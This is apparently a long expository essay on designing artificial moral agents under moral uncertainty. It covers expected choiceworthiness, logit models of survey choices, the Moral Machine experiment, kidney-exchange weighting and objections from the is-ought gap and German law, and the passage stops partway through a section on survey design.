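# Empirical methods for capturing moral uncertainty in the design of artificial moral agents, and their limits

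## Moral uncertainty and the numbers a machine would need

An artificial moral agent is a machine designed to take moral considerations into account when it chooses between actions. One example would be a self-driving car that has to divide a risk between its passenger and a pedestrian. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) describes another, a hypothetical moderation program that has to decide whether a famous war photograph of a naked child stays on a social network. Many machines affect people without making moral decisions. Robots have replaced human jockeys in camel races, for example, which affects the jockeys' safety and livelihood, but a robot jockey does not weigh right against wrong. In a talk for the Carnegie Council, the ethicist Wendell Wallach used the term "explicit moral agents" for machines that do engage in moral decision-making.

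People disagree about what an artificial moral agent should do, and no moral theory is accepted widely enough to serve as its rulebook. One response is to measure the disagreement. Researchers ask people to choose between morally loaded options, estimate from their answers how much weight they give to lives, money and other considerations, and let the machine act on a mix of the views they find. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021) applies this approach to an imagined machine that makes policy choices for a society, using survey data on road policy. Its procedure is based on the philosophical idea of moral uncertainty.

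### Not knowing the facts and not knowing what is right

Moral uncertainty is not knowing which moral view is right, even when all the relevant facts are known. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), Alice can spend £20 on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts, but she may still not know whether she is obliged to give the money away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. If she instead wondered whether the nets would reach the children, she would be uncertain about a fact, and better evidence would help her.

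MacAskill and colleagues think moral uncertainty is normal for anyone who reflects on ethics, because the subject is difficult and intelligent people still disagree after long thought. People are also overconfident in general. In psychological studies, subjects who say they are 98 per cent certain of something are wrong about 30 per cent of the time, and MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to expect better in ethics, where nobody can check the answers.

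### Averaging over theories

The usual formal treatment goes back to MacAskill's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), which describes a decision-maker who faces a set of possible actions and takes several moral theories seriously. Turning this description into a calculation requires two more inputs.

The choiceworthiness W_t(a) is how good or right action a is according to theory t, all things considered. Some theories only rank actions, but for now we assume that choiceworthiness is a number. The credence C(t) is the degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that theory t is correct. The credences in all the theories under consideration add up to 1.

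The expected choiceworthiness of an action is then the average of its choiceworthiness across the theories, with each theory counting in proportion to its credence:

W(a) = Σ_t C(t) × W_t(a)

MacAskill's rule is to choose the action for which this number is highest.

A case from the later book shows how the rule can recommend the action favoured by the less probable theory. Someone could seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to another group. On the outcomes view, causing harm is no worse than letting it happen, so she should intervene, though the stakes are small. On the do-no-harm view, intervening is gravely wrong. She gives the outcomes view a probability of 51 per cent and the do-no-harm view 49 per cent. MacAskill and colleagues describe the verdicts only in words. The numbers below are one possible way to represent them, with 0 for a permissible action and negative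 numbers for wrong ones.

| | Outcomes view (credence 0.51) | Do-no-harm view (credence 0.49) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene | 0 | −20 | 0.51 × 0 + 0.49 × (−20) = −9.8 |
| Leave things alone | −1 | 0 | 0.51 × (−1) + 0.49 × 0 = −0.51 |

Under the rule, leaving things alone scores much higher than intervening, although she thinks it is probably the wrong choice. With these stakes, intervening would score higher only if she were more than 20/21 (about 95 per cent) confident in the outcomes view.

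The rule can also pick an action that no theory ranks first. In another of MacAskill's cases, a doctor named Susan has one vial of a drug and three patients, a man and two chimpanzees. She is evenly split between thinking that chimpanzees' welfare has no moral value and thinking that it matters as much as a human's. MacAskill scores giving the man the whole vial at 100 on the first view and 0 on the second. The man benefits equally on both views, so the scores apparently reflect how the choice compares with the alternatives. Treating only the chimpanzees scores 0 and 200. Dividing the drug nearly cures the man and half cures the chimpanzees, and scores 99 and 199. The averages are 50, 100 and 149, so Susan should divide the drug. She knows that this is slightly wrong whichever view is correct, but it protects her against doing something very wrong.

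MacAskill defends the averaging by analogy with ordinary risk. When people do not know the facts, the standard advice is to weigh the value of each possible outcome by its probability. It seems arbitrary to him to drop that advice just because the doubt concerns morality. The book argues that people can assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths, supposing there are any, could not have been otherwise. Its example is a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth digit of pi is a 7. The digit could not have been otherwise, but 10 cents is a fair price for anyone who has not worked it out. MacAskill also describes a woman who is unsure whether to eat chicken and cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences matter morally. He thinks it would be strange if she had to find out which it was before deciding whether to eat the chicken.

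The philosopher Luca Zanetti, writing for the London School of Economics, finds the chicken argument unconvincing. He argues that someone torn between moral theories must know what those theories are and what they prescribe, so she should be able to tell how much of her doubt is moral. He adds that it is reasonable to treat kinds of uncertainty differently, since risk analysts often handle chance events in one way and gaps in knowledge in another. Zanetti also shows that, with averaging, a theory the decision-maker thinks almost certainly false can determine her choice simply because its numbers are large. Suppose she has a credence of 0.495 in each of two theories that put option C at 100 and option A at 0, and a credence of 0.01 in a third that puts A at 9,999 and C at 0. Option C then averages 99 and option A averages 99.99, so she should choose A.

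The same mechanism looked like sensible caution in the 51/49 case. Whether the result is prudent or absurd depends on the numbers, so their source matters.

### Bogosian's uncertain machine

Early work in machine ethics, the field that tries to give machines explicit moral reasoning, looked for a moral theory to program. The main candidates were consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and deontology, which judges them by duties and prohibitions. According to Martinho and colleagues, this work never overcame the disagreement between the theories. In 2017, Kyle Bogosian argued that designers should stop trying to pick one theory and instead make machines fundamentally uncertain about morality. He adapted MacAskill's framework to do this.

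Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, report two reasons Bogosian gives for designing machines to account for moral uncertainty. First, engineers, policymakers and philosophers have to cooperate on these machines, and moral disagreement makes that hard. At worst, the project becomes an ideological fight over whose theory to build in. Second, where opinion is spread over many theories, a machine that follows just one is unlikely to be following the right one.

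MacAskill's thesis contains an objection to simply following the most probable theory, as a designer might want the machine to do. Suppose Sophie follows this rule and has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism (the view that one should produce as much well-being as possible) and 40 per cent in a rival. She then learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions and gives each 30 per cent. The rival is now the most probable theory, so she must do the opposite of what she planned, although nothing relevant to her decision has changed. Averaging avoids this as long as both versions assign the same values to the actions in front of her, because two weights of 0.3 then have the same effect as one of 0.6.

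Bogosian's statistical reason has some force, but it is a better argument against committing to one theory than for using the average. If each theory is probably wrong, a blend of them may well be wrong too, and in Susan's case she is certain that the recommended action is wrong. The average does offer some protection against grave mistakes. The practical reason is also weaker than it looks, because people who cannot agree on a theory may not agree on credences either. They can at least compromise on credences, which come in degrees, but not on the choice of a single theory.

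The formula is convenient for a computer. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) applies it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The paper replaces the usual reward with the credence-weighted sum of the theories' choiceworthiness, and ordinary training methods then apply. The remaining task is to supply the credences and the choiceworthiness values.

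### Neither number comes from philosophy

MacAskill and colleagues argue at length about how to use credences, but apart from their case for being reasonably unsure, they leave what those credences should be outside the scope of their book. They also stay neutral on whether the formula should use the credences a person actually has or the ones she ought to have.

MacAskill's thesis has an example of how much this leaves open. Peter Singer has argued that people in rich countries are obliged to give much of their income to the very poor, and MacAskill considers whether someone who doubts the argument should give anyway, to be safe. He takes $3,400 as the cost of saving a child's life and asks how much worse it would be to keep the money if Singer is right than to give it away if Singer is wrong. His intuition is that it would be at least ten times worse, but perhaps less than a hundred times.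 With a factor of ten, a credence of 10 per cent in Singer's conclusion is enough to make giving the better choice. With a factor just short of a hundred, a credence below 1 per cent is too little. He calls the calculation very rough, and anyone whose credence lies between those figures needs a definite factor to get an answer. In the later *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) warns that philosophers have drawn practical conclusions from moral uncertainty too simplistically, partly because there are many reasonable ways to compare the stakes of different theories.

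Another problem is that the units of the choiceworthiness values are arbitrary. Even when a theory fixes how large one moral difference is compared with another, multiplying all its numbers by the same positive amount leaves the theory unchanged, much as lengths in feet and in metres describe the same room. This rescaling is harmless within one theory, but it can reverse a decision that depends on several. If we divide the do-no-harm view's numbers in the 51/49 table by 100, intervening scores −0.2 instead of −20 and is still wrong on that view. But the expected choiceworthiness of intervening is now −0.098, against −0.51 for leaving things alone, so the rule now favours intervening. Ecoffet and Lehman make the same point with one theory measured in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", and they doubt that anyone can find a common scale for theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology.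 Where theories give only rankings, or numbers on unrelated scales, MacAskill and Bogosian use voting and normalising rules instead of the plain average.

Philosophers know about both gaps. According to Sepielli (2018), two of the most serious worries about this approach concern the formula's two inputs, namely how to assign intermediate probabilities to moral claims and how to compare values across theories.

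People who build or design such systems have mostly worked around the problem. Ecoffet and Lehman treat the credences as given, either "by the system designer's beliefs" or by a survey of the people affected. Bogosian suggested using the rates at which philosophers endorse each theory. Takeshita and colleagues looked these up in a survey of philosophers and found 32 per cent for consequentialism, 31 for deontology and 37 for virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express. They treated the three as equal. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) use credences to represent the proportions of people who favour each theory, and explicitly leave aside how to obtain the exact choiceworthiness values.

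Their example shows how much that omission matters. A small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. It can save an unconscious patient in one room or a scarce supply of insulin in another, which many diabetics may need if the blockade continues. Suppose half the population wants the robot to follow a rule of helping whoever is in immediate danger, and half wants it to save the most lives. If each view gets a credence of 0.5, the decision depends entirely on how bad it is to break the rule compared with how bad it is to lose the insulin, which cannot be determined by counting supporters.

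### Reading values off choices

Martinho and colleagues propose to estimate both inputs from people's choices. They treat the credence in a theory as the share of the population that adheres to it, or equivalently the chance that a randomly drawn person does. Whether that share can serve as a degree of belief is open to dispute. They treat choiceworthiness as utility, the economists' term for the value a person attaches to an option. A latent class model, which sorts people into a few unobserved groups with different values, then estimates the shares and the values together.

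The statistics come from discrete choice analysis, a branch of economics that studies how people pick one option from a limited set. Its basic assumption is that a choice is a signal of hidden value. The signal is imperfect. People are somewhat inconsistent, they differ from one another, and the analyst never observes everything that matters to them. So the model splits the utility U of an option into two parts:

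U = V + ε

V is the part the analyst can relate to the features of the option, such as the deaths it would prevent or the tax it would require. The noise term, ε, covers everything else. A person picks the option with the highest U, which is usually but not always the one with the highest V. Economists call this random utility theory.

To get from values to predictions, the analyst has to assume something about the noise. The most common assumption is that it follows a particular bell-like curve, the type I extreme value distribution, with a variance of π²/6, and that it is independent from one option to the next. The probability that someone chooses action a then has a simple form, the logit formula:

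P(a) = exp(V_a) / Σ_j exp(V_j)

The sum runs over all the options on offer, and exp(V) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power V.

If a safer road policy has a value V of 1 and a cheaper one has a value of 0, then exp(V) is 2.718 for the safer policy and 1 for the cheaper one. The probability of choosing the safer policy is therefore 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73 per cent. It would rise to 95 per cent if the gap in value were 3 and fall to 50 per cent if there were no gap. Adding the same amount to both values doesn't change the probability, so we can infer only differences in value from choices.

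In practice, analysts observe people's choices and use the formula to find the values that make those choices most likely, a procedure called maximum likelihood estimation. If 73 out of 100 people choose the safer policy, the best estimate of the gap is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is 0.99. The expected choiceworthiness formula takes this kind of number as input.

However, the formula fixes the amount of noise in advance, so every estimate measures value relative to noise. Suppose the same people, with the same convictions, answered in a hurry and the spread of the noise doubled. Only 62 per cent would then choose the safer policy, and the analyst would report a gap of about 0.5 instead of 1. From these answers alone, she could not tell whether people cared less about safety or had answered less carefully. The arbitrary scale that troubled the philosophers therefore remains, and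 it now depends partly on how consistently people answer.

The figure of 73 per cent also fits very different populations. All 100 people might lean mildly towards safety, each with a 73 per cent chance of choosing the safer policy, or 73 might firmly favour that policy while 27 oppose it just as firmly. A logit model with one set of values for everybody returns the same estimate for both. To tell them apart, researchers need several answers from each person and a model that allows for more than one set of values.

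## The case for measuring moral judgments, and the objection that facts cannot settle values

Statistics can turn people's choices into numbers, but designers still need a reason to let a machine act on them. We can set out the case as four premises:

1. No moral theory commands general agreement, so designers cannot simply program the right one.
2. Theories rarely tell us how much of one good to give up for another.
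3. A machine that acts for many people owes them some account of their views.
4. Researchers can measure those views.

Few people dispute that moral theories are contested. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) report that the philosopher Ryan Tonkens concludes from this that trying to program ethics into machines is pointless. One of their own examples shows how theories leave trade-offs open. An elderly person asks her robot for a fourth glass of wine. A theory may require the robot to respect her wishes and also to protect her health, without specifying how much damage to her health would justify a refusal.

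Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, argue that neither engineers nor ethicists should decide alone how self-driving cars behave in a crash. Their reason is largely practical, since citizens won't use the cars if they reject the ethicists' answer. This is a weaker claim than saying that people have a right to be heard, because a carmaker could deal with the practical problem through good advertising.

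### Machines built on a theory

The older approach to machine ethics, known as top-down, tried to do without public opinion. Designers give a machine general principles, and the machine works out what those principles require in each case. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics are the famous fictional example, and his plots depend on conflicts between the laws.

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson developed a more flexible version, which they describe in Poulsen, Byford and colleagues' *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). Their robot for elder care has several prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. It must respect the patient's autonomy, follow the doctor's instructions, avoid harm and keep its own battery charged. These duties have no fixed order of strength. To resolve conflicts, the Andersons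 collect cases in which applied ethicists find the right action clear, and derive from them a decision principle for that one area of work.

So even here the weights come from human judgments, though the judges are experts. The Andersons also think we should not let machines act autonomously where people disagree about the correct behaviour. This policy is cautious, but it means their method does not cover cases of moral disagreement. Adam Poulsen, writing in the same collection, goes further and doubts that theories like utilitarianism are the best way to program a machine's morality or even to represent human morality.

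### Forty million decisions about crashing cars

The Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016, showed visitors a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident and asked what the car should do. In one dilemma, the brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, but they had no way to ask for equal treatment of the two groups.

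The site was available in ten languages. Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Each session had 13 dilemmas, one entirely random and two about each of six features of the potential victims (species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status). The program also varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These nine factors allow about 26 million possible dilemmas. Because the program combined the factors at random, other differences between the groups tend to average out. The researchers could then measure a feature's influence by comparing how often people spared characters with and without it.

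The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing older ones, so people choosing between the two spared the young about three times in four. Respondents also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. They had a moderate preference for pedestrians who obeyed the law and a weak one for pedestrians over passengers.

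About 493,000 visitors filled in a survey about themselves. Age, education, gender, income, politics and religion had little effect on the results, and none of them reversed a preference. Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
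- The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Respondents there also cared less about sparing humans over pets and favoured women and fit people especially strongly.

The respondents selected themselves. Awad and colleagues describe their sample as arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to use driverless cars first, and they warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word. They are somewhat reassured that the clusters resemble cultural groupings known from other research. This resemblance is a good sign that people weren't clicking at random, but it doesn't show what those who never visited the site would have chosen. The large number of answers reduces chance variation, which is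 why the standard error of the age result is only 0.0008, but it doesn't remove the bias from who chose to respond.

The scenarios also assumed that the car can identify exactly who is in front of it and predict exactly who will die. Awad and colleagues call this assumption technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable.

### From survey answers to kidneys

The Moral Machine only measures moral judgments. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2018) goes further by putting measured weights into an algorithm and simulating the consequences.

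Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors. With many pairs and longer chains of swaps, finding the combination that allows the most transplants is too hard for a person, so exchanges in several countries use computers. Freedman and colleagues give three reasons to leave a moral decision to a computer. The decision may require a calculation that people cannot do, as in kidney exchange. It may have to be made too fast for a human, as in a car crash. Or it may be too small to bother anyone with, like the choice of a single online advertisement, even though millions of such choices matter together.

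The team began by asking 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, which characteristics of patients should and should not affect their priority. Most said race should not. The three most popular categories were age, health problems that people generally regard as controllable, and health problems unrelated to kidney disease that they regard as involuntary. The last of these came up 44 times. The next most popular category, whether the patient had dependents, came up 18 times, and the team dropped it.

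They then gave each category two values. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. This made eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people decided which patient in each of the 28 pairs should get a single kidney.

To turn the answers into weights, the team used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient profile i a score p_i. The probability that a respondent chooses profile i over profile j is

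P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

If we write each score as exp(V), this is the logit formula for two options. The team set the highest score to 1.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Chosen in | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | frequent | healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
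| 30 | frequent | cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | frequent | healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | frequent | cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

According to the model, 81 per cent of people would choose the first patient over the second (1 / 1.236 = 0.81). The first score is more than four times the second, but Freedman and colleagues point out that this does not make saving the first patient four times as important. Respondents may agree almost unanimously about a difference that each considers small.

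The team used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then selects the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number. Suppose one patient with blood type A has a donor with type B, and two patients with type B each have a donor with type A. Only one of the type B patients can take part in a swap. The standard algorithm chooses between them based on technical details of the software, while the modified algorithm chooses the one with the higher score.

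In simulations of five years of daily matching, both algorithms found a kidney for about 61.7 per cent of patients. The standard algorithm matched patients of every profile at roughly the same rate. The modified one matched patients with the highest score nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. Almost all of the difference occurred among pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O, the donor has type AB, or both.

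The team also replaced the scores with numbers that kept the same order but ran only from 1 down to 0.993. The results hardly changed. Only the ranking mattered, so measurement errors that left it intact would have had little effect. But this depends on using the scores only to break ties between options with the same number of transplants. If the algorithm could give up one transplant to favour better-liked patients, the size of the scores would matter a great deal. Freedman and colleagues thought that use would be inappropriate, since they had never asked anyone to compare different numbers of patients. They do not recommend using their scores in a real exchange.

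### What a majority cannot show

In the eighteenth century, David Hume complained that writers on morality pass from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. The same complaint applies to moral surveys. Most respondents would spare the child, but it does not follow that a car ought to. We need another premise, such as "cars ought to do what most people prefer", which is itself a moral claim. Surveying people about that claim would only give us one more fact about what they think.

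Defenders of measurement may not be very troubled by this, because every moral argument needs a moral premise somewhere. But this premise also has implications that are harder to accept. The respondents who favoured children also favoured executives over homeless people, so if a majority can make it right to spare the child, it can also make it right to run over the homeless man. Someone who acts on the first result and ignores the second must have a standard that did not come from the survey, and it is then unclear why she needed the survey.

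The kidney study has the same weakness at its first stage. The model excluded race because most of the 100 respondents found its use unacceptable. If most had approved, nothing in the procedure itself would have excluded it.

In June 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a government-appointed panel of fourteen experts, published twenty rules for automated vehicles that partly conflict with the Moral Machine results. Some of the rules fit those results. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, and rule 9 says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. But rule 9 also strictly prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident. The ban on age distinctions conflicts with one of the three strongest preferences that Awad and colleagues found, as they acknowledge.

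The prohibition has since become law. According to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2021), an amendment to the Road Traffic Act that came into force in July 2021 requires an accident avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid harming people, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics such as age or sex. A driverless car that followed the Moral Machine's respondents on this point would therefore be illegal in Germany.

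This does not prove the respondents wrong. A law is also just a fact about what some people decided, and one could argue that a child has more life to lose. But another forty million responses would not resolve the disagreement, because it is about whether age should count.

The philosopher John Harris is much harsher. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), he accuses Awad and colleagues of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" and reconstructs their reasoning in four steps, and he thinks the experiment fails at every one. In his account, they first find out what the public prefers. Second, they use this to claim popular acceptance and to persuade owners and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions. Third, they presume that citizens' agreement amounts to a moral licence, and fourth, they take that licence as permission to program cars to spare or condemn people outside the vehicle when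 those people's deaths would save the vehicle and its occupants.

Harris's argument is a powerful criticism of the general approach, but it is only partly fair to the paper. Awad and colleagues write that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy". They also advise governments that refuse to favour children to prepare an explanation, which would make no sense if they thought the survey settled the matter. Their respondents leaned slightly towards saving pedestrians rather than passengers, so the data do not support the permission in Harris's last step. But the paper ends with the hope that communities will decide what is right and that machines will "unerringly follow these moral preferences", and Harris's attack on the idea of a moral licence does apply to that hope.

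### Evidence, legitimacy or a default

Defenders of measurement can fill the gap between "is" and "ought" in several ways, and each of them supports a different kind of survey.

One option is to treat moral judgments as evidence of what is right. Freedman and colleagues link their scoring method to research that interprets votes as noisy signals of an underlying truth. The classic result is Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time, because large numbers amplify whatever tendency people already have.

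The Moral Machine data give some reason to doubt that people's moral errors are independent. Respondents from countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or that a society's egalitarian norms may affect both its level of inequality and its members' preferences. On either explanation, a million answers from one society are much weaker evidence than a million independent opinions. Treating the answers as evidence also assumes that there is a moral truth, which not everyone will grant.

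Still, it would be odd to give moral judgments no weight as evidence. Philosophers routinely test their theories against judgments about cases, and the Andersons build their robot's principle from them. This supports asking people who are informed and have had time to think, and then checking their answers for signs of bias. Freedman and colleagues recommend part of this when they say that whoever sets the priorities in a real exchange should be able to get expert advice, for example about the prognosis for skin cancer in remission.

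Another option is to drop the claim to truth and appeal to legitimacy. When a town votes on the route of a new road, the result gives the council a right to build it, even though it does not show that the route is morally correct. Perhaps a survey could authorise a machine in the same way. But the existing surveys look little like votes. A vote has a defined electorate, and voters know that the result will bind them. Visitors to the Moral Machine were playing what its makers call a "serious game". The 289 people who ranked kidney patients had no obvious standing to do so, and Freedman and colleagues say that a real system would need input from patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. In Germany, legitimacy counts against following the survey, because a democratic legislature has already decided the question.

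Legitimacy is easiest to establish when the people who supply the values also live with the consequences. Poulsen proposes care robots that adapt to each patient's values within fixed safety limits. If such a robot learns that its patient cares more about company than privacy, it can act on that preference without imposing a stranger's priorities on anyone. An algorithm that allocates kidneys cannot avoid imposing such priorities, because any advantage it gives one patient disadvantages another.

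The most modest defence of measuring moral judgments is that a machine has to make some choice. An organ exchange must break ties, and the weights that real exchanges use often come from a committee whose methods are opaque. A published survey looks quite good compared with that, or with breaking ties by quirks of the software. The argument is especially strong where all the available options are already acceptable, as they are among solutions with the same number of transplants.

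However, the exchange could draw lots instead of using surveys, giving patients in the same medical position the same chance. In the simulation, the standard algorithm already came close to this, matching about 62 per cent of patients in every profile. The survey weights saved no additional patients, but moved kidneys from older patients and heavy drinkers to younger and healthier ones. There may be good reasons for doing that, but the need to break ties does not justify it, because a lottery would also break them.

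### Whether to build such machines at all

All of these replies assume that someone should build the machine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that machine ethicists have not given good reasons to do so, and they propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

They distinguish between working in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. Corti, an AI program that listens to emergency calls, looks for signs in the caller's breathing and speech that someone may be having a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but it only advises the operator, who makes the decision. They also think many supposed problems of machine morality are problems of safety. Lawnmowers can hurt people, for example, and manufacturers responded by adding guards rather than by giving the machines moral reasoning. They reject the suggestion that machines could reason better than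 humans, because we would need a standard of moral truth to judge this and because handing over moral decisions could cause people to lose their own moral skills.

The contributors to Poulsen and colleagues' collection agree that research on artificial moral agents is worthwhile, but they disagree on most other points. The technologist Ben Byford argues that cars and trading algorithms act too quickly for a human to make each decision. The philosopher Fabio Fossa holds that automating a task that requires moral agency when a person does it gives the machine a moral role, whether or not anyone intends this. The Andersons object that critics concentrate on contested life-and-death cases, while most of the dilemmas their own care robot faces are ordinary, such as whether to remind a patient again to take medication. The roboticist Alan Winfield, by contrast, is sceptical about using such machines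 in the real world. He and a colleague showed that changing less than one line of code could make an ethical robot competitive or aggressive.

The wider field is just as divided. *Perspectives about artificial moral agents* (Martinho, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed scholars of AI ethics and found five main perspectives.

Byford and Fossa have a good reply to the Corti example. An operator has time to consider a warning, but nobody can intervene in the last half-second before a crash. This does not show that the car needs to weigh lives, though. The German commission tells designers to prevent dilemmas through better brakes, better sensors and defensive driving, and says that no one can program a response to genuine dilemmas that is beyond ethical question. For cars, then, van Wynsberghe and Robbins' preference for safety engineering has official support.

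The kidney exchange fits their argument less well, because the computer has to choose between patients and better safety features would not remove the choice. But the computer does not need to reason about ethics, since people can set the priorities in advance for it to apply. Public attitudes may depend on whether a machine makes moral decisions or only applies existing rules. Earlier research had found that people resist AI as a moral decision-maker. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which people rated AI more favourably than humans when its role was to uphold existing moral rules, because they suspected it less of ulterior motives. A machine running on survey weights falls between these two roles, because it follows rules that humans supplied, but nobody had settled on those rules before the researchers calculated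 them.

### Moral theory inside the measurement

Designers who measure moral judgments to avoid choosing a moral theory still make smaller theoretical choices at each stage, often without calling them that.

The first of these concerns what to ask. The Moral Machine included social status among its nine factors, and so it found a preference about social status. Freedman and colleagues tried to avoid this influence by letting respondents name the features. But the team still sorted the answers into categories, and one of these was health problems that people can supposedly control. Views of responsibility differ on whether patients have a weaker claim to treatment if their own behaviour contributed to their illness, so the category is contested. The team then chose drinking to represent it. A survey that described the same patients as having an addiction might have produced different weights.

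Designers must also decide how features combine into a value. Freedman and colleagues estimated their scores in two ways. The first gives each of the eight patients a separate score, and heavy drinking divides the score of a healthy 30-year-old by almost 10 but that of a healthy 70-year-old by only about 6. The second gives each feature a fixed importance, so drinking has to count equally against everyone, and whether it should is a moral question as well as a statistical one.

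Some moral views do not fit into a weighted sum. Under Rule 9 of the German commission, people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. Suppose we scored killing a bystander as −10 and each life saved as +1. Saving eleven lives would then outweigh killing the bystander, so the model would permit what the rule forbids. A researcher who fits such a model has already assumed that enough benefit can outweigh any harm. That assumption is closer to consequentialism than to duty-based theories, although the model was meant to be neutral between them. The kidney algorithm does contain one absolute rule, that the number of transplants comes first, but this rule came from the researchers, not the respondents.

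Finally, someone has to decide how to combine the answers. Freedman and colleagues merge everyone's choices into one score per patient, while Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a system based on voting. Even a simple average requires a decision about what to average over, such as people or countries. Among the countries that Awad and colleagues compared, the number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125. Counting every person equally gives the largest group more than 4,000 times the influence of the smallest, while counting every country equally gives one respondent in the smallest group more than 4,000 times the influence of one in the largest.

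## How the questions are put, and what changes when people may decline to choose

The Moral Machine and the kidney study were both choice experiments, surveys in which people choose between options whose features vary systematically. Their designers had to decide how to describe the victims or patients, which ones to pair, whom to ask and which answers to accept. Each decision can change the resulting moral weights.

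### Building a kidney question

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by age, number of dependent children and number of alcoholic drinks before the diagnosis. The survey screen gave drinks per day, although parts of the paper use drinks per week. In the larger of the two studies, the possible values of each feature, called its levels, ran from 25 to 70 for age, 0 to 2 for dependents and 1 to 5 for drinks. That makes 690 different patients and 237,705 different pairs, so each participant answered only 40 pairs, with values drawn at random.

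As in the Moral Machine, drawing the features at random keeps them uncorrelated, so the analyst can tell a preference for the young from a preference for the sober. McElfresh and colleagues cite earlier research in which the order of the questions and the set of options influenced the preferences people expressed. Their larger study used 150 random sequences and gave the same ones to the two groups they wanted to compare. As a check, they included a few pairs in which one patient was already dead, and they excluded the roughly one in eight participants who failed.

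The most informative pairs contain a trade-off. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public. They first asked each person which features should count, then built a pair from two features that person had named. In their example, patient A has three dependents and has waited one year for a kidney, while patient B has no dependents and has waited seven years, and the two are otherwise the same.

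Let w_d be the weight of one dependent and w_y the weight of one year of waiting. If values add up, A is worth 3w_d + w_y and B is worth 7w_y. Choosing A suggests that 3w_d is greater than 6w_y, so one dependent counts for more than two years of waiting. Choosing B suggests the opposite. If A had more dependents and had also waited longer, nearly everyone who cares about either feature would choose A, and the analyst would learn almost nothing about their relative weight. Choices are noisy, so a single answer is weak evidence, and participants therefore face dozens of pairs.

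The additive formula is a guess about how people think. Ten of the twenty people interviewed applied thresholds to a feature or transformed it in some other way. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Others thought waiting time mattered only after about five years. They took that figure from the interviewers, who had told everyone that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, so one sentence of background information affected how they weighed waiting time.

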